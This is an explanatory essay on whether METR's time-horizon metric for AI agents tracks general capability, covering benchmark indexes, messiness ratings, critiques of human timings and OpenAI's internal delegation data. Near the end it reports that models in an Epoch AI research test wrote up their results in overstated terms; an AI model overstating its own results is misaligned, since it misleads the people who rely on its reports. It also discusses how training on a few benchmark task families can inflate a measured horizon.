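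The example also shows that a task's length depends on how much the person doing it already knows. Ho can answer the job email in five minutes because he knows what he wants. METR times people who work without prior context, and a stranger hired to answer Ho's email might need an hour, mostly to learn about Ho. A model's failure at this "five-minute" task is therefore less surprising than it looks, but METR's figures are also harder to apply to ordinary jobs, where people rely on context they already have.

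### Whether difficulties share a unit

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* raises the more basic objection that hours seem a poor common unit for tasks that are difficult in very different ways. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three years to sail the Northwest Passage. The essay questions whether this makes Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading a hostile president to end a war are also difficult in very different ways.

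This argument about what difficulty is seems persuasive, but it is a weaker objection to using task length in practice, because a measure can predict well without capturing anything fundamental. The essay concedes this with the example of Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract visual patterns that turned out to correlate with many other mental abilities. One reader compared METR's trend to scaling laws, the regular relation between the size of a training run and a model's errors, which researchers rely on without fully understanding why it holds.

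The practical question is whether the relationship between human hours and AI difficulty is stable. If an hour of computer use were always as hard for AI as fifty hours of programming, the programming horizon would be fifty times as long, but anyone who knew one horizon could calculate the other.

### Different levels, similar growth

METR's study offers some support for a stable rate. Computer-use horizons were much shorter than software horizons but grew about as fast, and no field in the study showed growth slower than exponential. With a doubling time of four months, a field with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than software's would need 21 to 27 months to reach the current software horizon, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. A forecaster could then use today's software horizon as a rough guide to computer use two years from now.

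This may not extend very far. In METR's data, the doubling time was about three months for contest mathematics and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 500-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows between three- and fourfold. The ratio between the two horizons would change by a factor of nearly 150, so a fixed exchange rate between them would not hold.

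Estimates of growth within a single field are also unstable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, and later models exceeded even the faster trend. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's trend imply and are growing much more slowly.

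The choice of fields may also make growth look more uniform than it is. METR warns that people tend to build benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve, and that automatic scoring makes it easier for developers to train models on similar tasks. OSWorld was its only clear example of a field with short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether such fields usually catch up. Models might be improving slowly, or not at all, on work that no benchmark covers.

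Similar growth rates would not explain why time horizons rise together in different fields. If developers train models separately on mathematics, programming and using a computer by clicking, all three horizons can rise at the same pace without any skill carrying over from one field to another. The horizon in a fourth field without such training would then not rise.

The reply therefore supports using task length as a rough forecasting tool in fields where researchers have already measured both the gap and the growth rate. It gives much less support to the claim that a particular model is close to general, because growth rates describe progress across successive models. A law firm deciding whether to use this year's model needs to know how well it does legal work now, and the firm can't learn that from a week-long software horizon, even if legal ability is improving just as fast.

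## Does time horizon move with measures of general capability?

Nobody can test a model on every kind of work. A quicker way to check whether time horizons reflect general ability is to compare them with a general capability index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks. If they do, models with longer horizons should also have higher index scores. This is the case, but the two measures could agree closely simply because both have risen over time.

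### How an index combines benchmarks

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI. It can't be a plain average of benchmark scores, because a model that had taken only easy tests would then beat one that had taken only hard tests. The method behind it, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together:

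score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model whose ability is one unit below the difficulty scores 27% if the slope is 1 and 5% if the slope is 3.

A computer estimates these values by starting from the same guess for every model and every benchmark, then adjusting them all until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Fitting all the scores together lets them compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

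The scale is arbitrary, since adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, and that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The ECI therefore covers much less than the range of human work, though it is broader than METR's suite.

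### How closely the two agree

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They used about 60% of the models that had both figures and tested the line on the rest. The R² was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The resulting conversion, with the horizon in minutes, is

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, while SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repairs, did worse than no predictor at all, even though the time horizon is based largely on software tasks. The small number of models probably explains these odd results, since only about ten had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

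Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, adding internal benchmarks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI read the index values off Anthropic's chart and used them to predict time horizon, with an R² above 0.99. The fitted line predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's suite at the time couldn't properly test the second prediction because its longest task was 30 hours.

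The growth rates match too. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that ratio, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for recent models.

### Why release dates inflate the correlation

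Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will correlate. The number of satellites in orbit, for example, has grown quickly since 2019 and would predict the time horizon of the best AI model quite well.

To see how much of an R² of 0.85 could come from this, suppose that the index and the log horizon each consist of a shared upward trend plus random variation of their own. Let V be the variance due to the trend and N the variance of the random part, the same for both measures. The correlation between them is then

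r = V / (V + N)

An R² of 0.85 between index score and time horizon means a correlation of 0.92. A shared trend over time would be enough to produce that correlation if it accounted for 92% of the variance in each measure. In that case, knowing a model's index score would not improve a prediction of its horizon based on its release date.

If we look only at models from a period one tenth as long, the trend's variance falls to a hundredth while the random variation stays the same, so the correlation drops from 0.92 to 0.11.

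Epoch AI uses METR's time horizons as its example of how a wide range of model release dates raises correlations between benchmarks. In its comparison, METR's data cover an unusually long period, from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models correctly. The benchmarks it compared generally agree with one another, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category such as coding and 0.68 between categories.

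A low correlation between time horizon and the index would have been strong evidence against inferring general capability from task length. The high correlation therefore supports that inference, but only weakly, because unrelated measures could also have correlated highly with the index.

### Comparing models of the same date

A better test removes the effect of release date (detrending). One way is to predict each model's index score and log horizon from its release date, then check whether models with higher index scores than predicted also have longer horizons than predicted. Another is to compare models with different strengths that were released at about the same time. If horizons follow general ability, the model with the higher index score should have the longer horizon, even if the other model is better at programming.

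Neither regression above does this, but there are enough figures for a rough attempt. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original horizons for three 2025 models, and *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) gives the original horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All four come from METR's first task suite, so they differ from later estimates for the same models. The expected horizons below come from putting Ho and colleagues' ability scores into their conversion formula.

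| Model | Release in 2025 | Ability | Expected horizon | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

Horizon rises with both ability and release date across these four models, so they can't separate the two. Claude Opus 4 is a better test because it came out in May 2025, a month after o3, but had a lower ability score of 2.26. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* notes that it also had a shorter horizon than o3, despite Anthropic's focus on coding. Its later release and that focus should both have given it the longer horizon. General ability predicted the order correctly, though this is only one comparison.

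The errors in the table are slight evidence the other way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 60% longer than its ability predicts and GPT-5's is 25% shorter, as one would expect if horizons partly reflected Anthropic's emphasis on software. However, METR's confidence intervals are much wider than either error.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. According to *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have scored higher in software engineering than expected from their general ECI, and lower in mathematics. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point. With enough models from the same few months, researchers could properly test whether the general, software engineering or mathematics index best predicts time horizon.

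### A second component beside general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) uses principal component analysis to examine how models' strengths differ. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation.

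The first component covered about half the variation. All of its main weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The second was much smaller and only just distinguishable from noise, but its largest weights form a clear pattern:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight on second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
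| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Agentic tasks have positive weights on this component, while vision and the hardest mathematics have negative ones. The five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models, and the one with the lowest was GPT-5.

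The result matters for time horizons because METR's tasks are also tasks for agents. A developer can apparently make a model better at acting in a loop with tools than expected from its general ability. If METR's horizon also has a positive weight on the second component, the horizon could grow without any gain in general ability.

This effect seems limited, because GPT-5 was the least Claude-like model in the analysis, yet its horizon was the longest METR had measured when it came out. SWE-bench Verified, which resembles much of METR's suite, also has one of the larger weights on the general component and isn't among the main benchmarks on the second component. The analysis is weakened by missing data, since many models had not been run on many of the tests and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models.

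Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant general component in models' scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work to improve each one because customers want models that do everything. The scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a longer time horizon would be a reason to expect better performance on an untested kind of work only in the deep world. Epoch AI takes the second component of the scores as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding hadn't also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

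### Lewis's argument that the gains may be linear

The best ECI score rises in roughly a straight line, while time horizons grow exponentially. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that these are the same trend measured on different scales.

Gregory Lewis begins with METR's logistic curve, which has the same form as the index formula, with the log of the horizon in place of the model's ability and the log of the task length in place of the benchmark's difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from AI models' scores.

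METR also gives every model the same tasks, so the share of tasks a model completes contains nearly all the information used to fit the curve. Lewis finds that the horizon about doubles with every six percentage points, so a model that goes from 60% to 72% would about quadruple its horizon. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 had already reproduced the exponential trend from models' overall accuracy, without knowing which tasks they had passed.

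A METR employee replied to shash42 that the trend is exponential when fitted with other curves as well as the logistic. The employee explained that this happens because the suite's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate, and models consistently do worse on longer tasks.

Lewis then asks why task lengths should be spread out like that, and suggests that the reason lies in people:

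human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

A task that is one unit harder takes the same person ten times as long. An adult remembers the answer to a times-table question almost at once, while a child who hasn't learned it must work it out. A doctoral exam question in mathematics might take Lewis weeks with the textbooks, and a doctoral student far less time. Few people would say the student is therefore hundreds of times better at mathematics. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions support the general pattern, since the times tend to be evenly spread around a typical value on a logarithmic scale. METR's finding that contractors took many times longer than maintainers to fix the same issues also supports it.

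If this is right, a model that improves by one unit of difficulty every year will have a horizon that grows tenfold every year. The growth would be exponential because of how people slow down on harder tasks, even though the model improves at a steady rate.

Lewis's best example uses METR's horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to horizon, this 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than everything from the invention of computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.4 doublings between GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5. By Lewis's conversion, it is a gain of about eight percentage points on the task suite, which is a much more believable improvement for a new version.

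Lewis accepts that one can read the numbers either way. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much, even if it isn't twice as capable. METR also found the spread of human times by timing people, and it could have been different. But the argument does undermine a common reading of the chart, that exponential growth in time horizons shows AI in general is improving exponentially.

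The ECI's straight line is no more reliable, because the distances between models' scores depend on the shape of the curve in its formula. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a line that is straight in the middle and flat at both ends, and it fitted the data equally well. Epoch AI maintains that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis compares this to IQ, where the scoring method makes the step from 85 to 100 the same size as the step from 130 to 145, but nobody has shown that the two steps are equal gains in intelligence.

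The two measures also sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90% for the ECI in April 2024 and 40% for METR's horizon that October, and treats the two as consistent. Lewis suggests that both accelerations could come from the tests. Benchmarks released since 2024 focus more on reasoning, and their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. METR's suite has a similar change, from tasks lasting seconds to longer ones. The ECI formula corrects for slope, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is a good reason for progress to have sped up. But if both measures share this flaw, their agreement doesn't confirm that it did.

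### What the human times add

If the log horizon is just an ability score, researchers should be able to produce much the same chart without converting anything into human time. Nguyen and Fithian did this with METR's data. Their model gives each AI an ability score, which they rescaled to METR's units. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own recalculated horizons did. They suggest that METR's method may be measuring ability while reporting it as time.

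Between about 2 and 30 minutes, time horizon can increase a lot with little gain in general capability, because tasks in that range that take humans longer are hardly more difficult. In Nguyen and Fithian's refitted model, an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

Their data also show that success depends on much besides task length. When an AI attempted the same task several times, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would have been about 60% if only task length and the AI's overall ability mattered. Each task evidently has other features that make it reliably easy or hard for a particular AI.

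The data end at tasks of about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for longer tasks. The week-long horizons reported in November 2026 are outside that range, so a doubling there may represent a larger or smaller gain in ability than earlier doublings.

*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a method that estimates a task's difficulty from how AI models perform on it, then uses that estimate to predict how long a person would take. This would be far cheaper than timing people, but it can work only where the time a task takes people is closely linked to its difficulty for AI, and in many job families the two don't seem to be.

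### Raising the horizon by training on one kind of task

In 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours. According to shash42, METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range, many of them cybersecurity contests in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. METR had also published descriptions of such tasks. A developer could therefore buy or generate a lot of training data on these contests and raise its model's horizon, perhaps without improving it at anything else.

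A few tasks can greatly affect a model's measured time horizon, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of the six between two and four hours. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on such work for safety reasons. The failures lowered the fitted curve and left the model with a 59-minute horizon.

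Lewis's conversion suggests that a model could nearly double its horizon by learning to pass about 14 more tasks of one kind, or 6% of METR's 228 tasks. The real effect would probably be smaller, because METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Contest training might also improve a model's debugging in general, in which case some of the gain would reflect broader ability.

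There is no public evidence that a developer has done this to improve its place on the chart, and shash42 doesn't accuse anyone of it. Developers also have commercial reasons to train on the same kinds of work, and the effect on the horizon is the same whatever the motive. OpenAI, for example, has said that it targets cybersecurity and machine learning engineering with its Codex models.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) comes closest to checking whether models have trained on the tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, with a request not to train on it. When METR counts only the private tasks, most models' horizons change by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5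 never did.

Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate, because RE-Bench is about optimisation and Opus 4.6 is also very good at other optimisation tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how strongly a few tasks can affect the result. If so, Opus 4.6 gained almost five hours of time horizon from being unusually good at one kind of problem.

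### Ranking models and measuring the gaps

On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 still has a longer horizon than Opus 4.5, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.5. Measured in doublings, the gap shrinks by more than half.

METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses at task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value, and that the guesses for the longest tasks are probably too high, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The correction would mostly narrow the gap between the newest models and older ones.

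The November 2026 robustness check by ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons, and the confidence intervals widened by only 14%. A uniform error in those times would change neither the order of the models nor the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them faster. If it did, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short compared with the easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

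Forecasts depend more than rankings do on the size of the gaps between models. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the same data. The curves fit equally well but gave very different forecasts.

The ECI and the time horizon both rank models reasonably well, which may be all someone needs when choosing between two models for similar technical work. But calling a model "close to general" is a claim about distance, which requires evenly spaced units and a known endpoint. The ECI has no maximum, and no particular time horizon on METR's suite marks the point at which a model becomes general.

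## Do long benchmark tasks predict open-ended work?

Most professional work has no program to score it. A manager who asks for a better way to train new staff may not know what "better" means until they have seen some bad attempts. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks, like those in most AI benchmarks, are well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. Task length could still predict how agents will do on open-ended work if tasks that take a person equally long are about equally hard for an agent, however clear their goals are. Testing this requires comparing tasks of the same length that differ in how clear the goal is, how good the feedback is and how much judgment they need.

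### METR's messiness ratings

Kwa and colleagues made this comparison within their own suite of tasks. They listed 16 "messiness factors" that tend to make real work harder than benchmark tasks, and gave each task one point for every factor it has. The factors include limited resources, irreversible mistakes, surroundings that change while the agent works, real-time coordination with others, an incomplete description of how the result will be scored, and no means of checking the result.

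METR's tasks were clean by this standard, averaging 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

To separate the effect of messiness from that of length, the researchers predicted agents' success on each task from its length and compared the prediction with the actual result. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower.

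That penalty can be converted into task length. With b at 0.6, roughly the average for METR's suite, success near the 50% mark falls by 15 percentage points each time the task length doubles. One point of messiness therefore lowers success about as much as half a doubling. A research paper that scores 9 is nearly six points messier than the average task, so it should be about as hard for an agent as an average task nine times as long. For a paper that scores 15, the multiplier is about 80. These are extrapolations, since no task in the suite was that messy, and ten factors together may lower success by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

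Agents did worse on the messier half of the tasks, but their success there rose at a similar pace. We would expect this if messiness multiplies a task's effective length by a fixed amount. If the length of task agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, they would overcome a ninefold multiplier in about a year and an 80-fold one in about two. We can't tell from the ratings whether the multiplier stays fixed for work much messier than METR's tasks.

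### Witkin's critique of the tasks and the timings

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws a much harsher conclusion from the same ratings. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this finding has a strong claim to be the headline result, because METR regards messiness as a feature of real work.

Witkin relies on five differences that Kwa and colleagues had listed themselves:

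| METR's tasks | An example from ordinary work |
|---|---|
| A program scores every result | An editor decides which of two accurate articles is better |
| No other agents take part | A supplier is negotiating for a higher price |
| Few tasks have tight limits on resources | The budget covers three experiments |
| Few tasks punish a single mistake | A wrong quotation has already gone to the customer |
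| The surroundings rarely change by themselves | A colleague edits the same code that afternoon |

The 30% figure fairly describes the models of early 2025, although length may explain part of the low score if the messier half also contains more of the long tasks. The figure is consistent with the finding that success was rising at a similar pace on both halves.

Witkin thinks the human timings are a worse problem. METR recruited 140 people for HCAST, the main part of the suite, largely through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin estimates about three successful timings per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more. It offered the fastest person on each task a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by the average time taken, but Witkin thinks the chance of winning it was too small to change people's behaviour. However, on a four-hour task with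 three people, a one-in-three chance of four hours' extra pay is worth 80 minutes' pay, so the incentive to work slowly was weaker than Witkin suggests.

The objection about context is stronger. METR's researchers watched 50 recordings of people at work and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin also cites METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers, in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At those ratios, a 40-hour horizon measured against people new to the work is equivalent to only two to eight hours for people who know it well. Witkin adds that experts might shorten the long tasks much more than the short ones, which would compress the scale and mean that progress is slower than the chart shows.

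METR gave no comment for Witkin's article, but some of its published work addresses these points. Kwa and colleagues wrote that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that can do days or weeks of software work. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors agreed that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support, but stood by the core results.

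Witkin also predicted that proper confidence intervals for the human times would be "enormous". ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that this uncertainty had only a small effect, which weakens Witkin's claim that the noise hides any signal. But the result doesn't rule out a bias that grows with task length, and better statistics wouldn't make the tasks more open-ended.

About a third of the HCAST task families that Witkin could identify had public solutions, which models may have memorised. But most models' time horizons barely changed when METR counted only its private tasks, so memorised answers probably explain little of the trend. They would help even less with open-ended work, which rarely has an answer to memorise.

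One reader replied to Witkin that the graph clearly contains some signal, and that critics should write down exactly where they expect it to stop generalising. This is reasonable, since researchers can test a prediction such as "agents will do much worse when their answers can't be checked automatically".

### Precisely specified software

Benchmark horizons can also underestimate how long a task agents can complete when the work is clearly specified. In March 2026, Cotra noted that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), and had moved a large game to a new system. Each would take one person weeks or months. Cotra wrote that agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than 100 hours on such extremely well-specified jobs, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours.

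Writing a C compiler is an unusually clear assignment, because C has a published standard and an agent can compile existing programs with both its own compiler and an established one, then compare the results. When an agent ports a game, the original shows what should happen after every key press. Other people made the difficult decisions about what to build, often decades earlier, and the estimate of weeks or months doesn't include their time.

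These are selected successes, so they don't give a success rate. Cotra says the agents did the jobs imperfectly, and nobody has counted the similar projects that failed. Still, the gap is at least eightfold, on work that differs from METR's suite only in how precisely the goal is specified.

Cotra mentions a colleague's proposal that could explain part of it. The calendar time a large team needs may be a better measure of a task's difficulty than the time one person needs alone. Work on a compiler with a complete specification divides fairly well among many programmers, so a team may finish it much faster than one person. Deciding what a new product should do is harder to speed up by adding people. The two jobs could therefore take a team equally long, even if one person would need months for the compiler and a week for the decision.

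How long the instructions took to write therefore matters when judging a claim that an agent did a month's work. If an engineer spent three weeks on a specification that left nothing to decide, the agent's month of work required very little judgment.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. It includes tasks whose results no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the evaluations. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

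According to Newsroom America, which relays MIT Technology Review's account, METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The verdict on the evaluations doesn't show how far they fell short, because neither a worthless design nor one that needs another day's work is useful. METR's employees also design evaluations for a living, so their standard is presumably higher than most people's.

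The same update found continued progress on long, checkable tasks, with horizons at about a work week and doubling every 3.6 months. The latest models could therefore do a week of well-defined technical work, but they couldn't design an evaluation that METR wanted to use. This is the clearest direct evidence that a long horizon doesn't guarantee good judgment.

MIT Technology Review attributes this to how models are trained. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training reinforces whatever succeeded. This suits those fields because a computer can check a program or a proof immediately. The method is harder to apply when success is unclear or slow to confirm. When a model chooses a new research direction, for example, it may take months to get a reliable result that training can reinforce.

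Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, called the more creative tests a welcome change and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. The tests cover only two kinds of task, both chosen for their relevance to AI research, which is a small sample of what people call judgment. For example, a nurse deciding which patient to see first also uses judgment, but gets feedback within minutes.

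### Delegated research at OpenAI

Another way to study open-ended work is to record what happens when people give agents their real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (first published September 2026) does this for the company's own researchers. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded at each request, and OpenAI leaves out sessions where the outcome is uncertain. It measures difficulty by the estimated time a human would take.

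A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

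This is rapid progress on real work, but performance is much lower than we would expect from a 40-hour horizon. An agent with that horizon and a b of 0.6 should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks.

Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says the agents stumbled on core software engineering in the second group.

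The contrast is hard to explain if poor judgment causes all of the shortfall. It is easy to test whether inference code runs and how fast, so models trained on checkable tasks should do well at it. Perhaps agents struggle with a large private codebase, or the standard for such code is very high. The tasks may also differ in length, since checking on a training run could be much quicker than rewriting the software that serves a model.

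Researchers tend not to delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers delegate harder tasks, which lowers the rate and hides some of the progress. OpenAI reports that people delegated higher-level and longer tasks more often during 2026. Even so, high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. The 46% is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could choose a good research question.

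OpenAI excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes, which probably also makes the agents look better than they are. The excluded sessions likely include many of the most open-ended ones, because their results can take longer to judge. A failed test shows that a bug fix didn't work, but a team may not know for months whether an analysis pointed it in the right direction.

The September report adds that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents with some human help succeeded on more than 70% of such tasks, twice the unassisted rate. Even a brief correction, such as telling the agent to use last week's dataset instead, may have supplied all the judgment that a six-hour task required.

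### Naam's comparison with the extrapolated trend

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted OpenAI's figures, and similar ones Google published about its own staff's use of AI, into time horizons at 80% success. He compared these with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate of about 9 minutes for Google. When he matched the models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

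Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew dramatically more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two bands in the table above, with each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
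|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend, while the 80% horizon, calculated from the same data, hardly changed. Success rates improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because they are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes.

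The ratio of 133 compares OpenAI's researchers with a horizon extrapolated from scores on a general capability index, not a measured one. METR's own figures suggest a shorter horizon. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours. That is 33 to 50 times Naam's 12 minutes, which agrees with his model-matched figure, so that figure is the better one to use.

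Even the ratio of 33 may compare estimates made for different people, since METR's assume a newcomer to the code and OpenAI's may assume a researcher who already knows it. If so, the fact that contractors are 5 to 18 times slower could account for most of the gap, and messiness would have to explain only a factor of two to seven.

Some requests are also impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find the bug behind a strange result when there is no bug. Naam lists this among the objections he has received. If a tenth of the requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and with b at 0.6 this more than halves its 80% horizon. If a quarter are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon, because it can't succeed at more than 75% of the requests.

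Twelve minutes is also in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. If the same holds for delegated work, a slightly better agent could have a much longer 80% horizon, and a 33-fold difference in time would overstate the difference in ability.

These problems make Naam's multiples unreliable as a measure of how much harder real research is. But his main warning, that METR's week is not the amount of work a researcher can hand over without supervision, still holds because it doesn't depend on the 80% horizon. In October, OpenAI's agents failed most tasks of two to four hours when they worked without help. It is harder to say whether the same is true at Anthropic, since Naam found little comparable data from it.

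### Two tests of research

Requests at a company are usually parts of a project that somebody else designed. Two studies gave agents more of the project.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

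The goal here was clear and the models could run experiments to test their ideas, so vague instructions and missing feedback can't explain much of the failure. The remaining difficulty was deciding which ideas were worth the money. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method. They still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that making a known idea work was also difficult.

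The standard was also high, because a method that other researchers notice has succeeded where many others failed. An ordinary researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. The result shows that these models fell far short of a good invention, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished, so the models couldn't have learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. An automatic test that checked only whether the code ran and produced output could have passed both.

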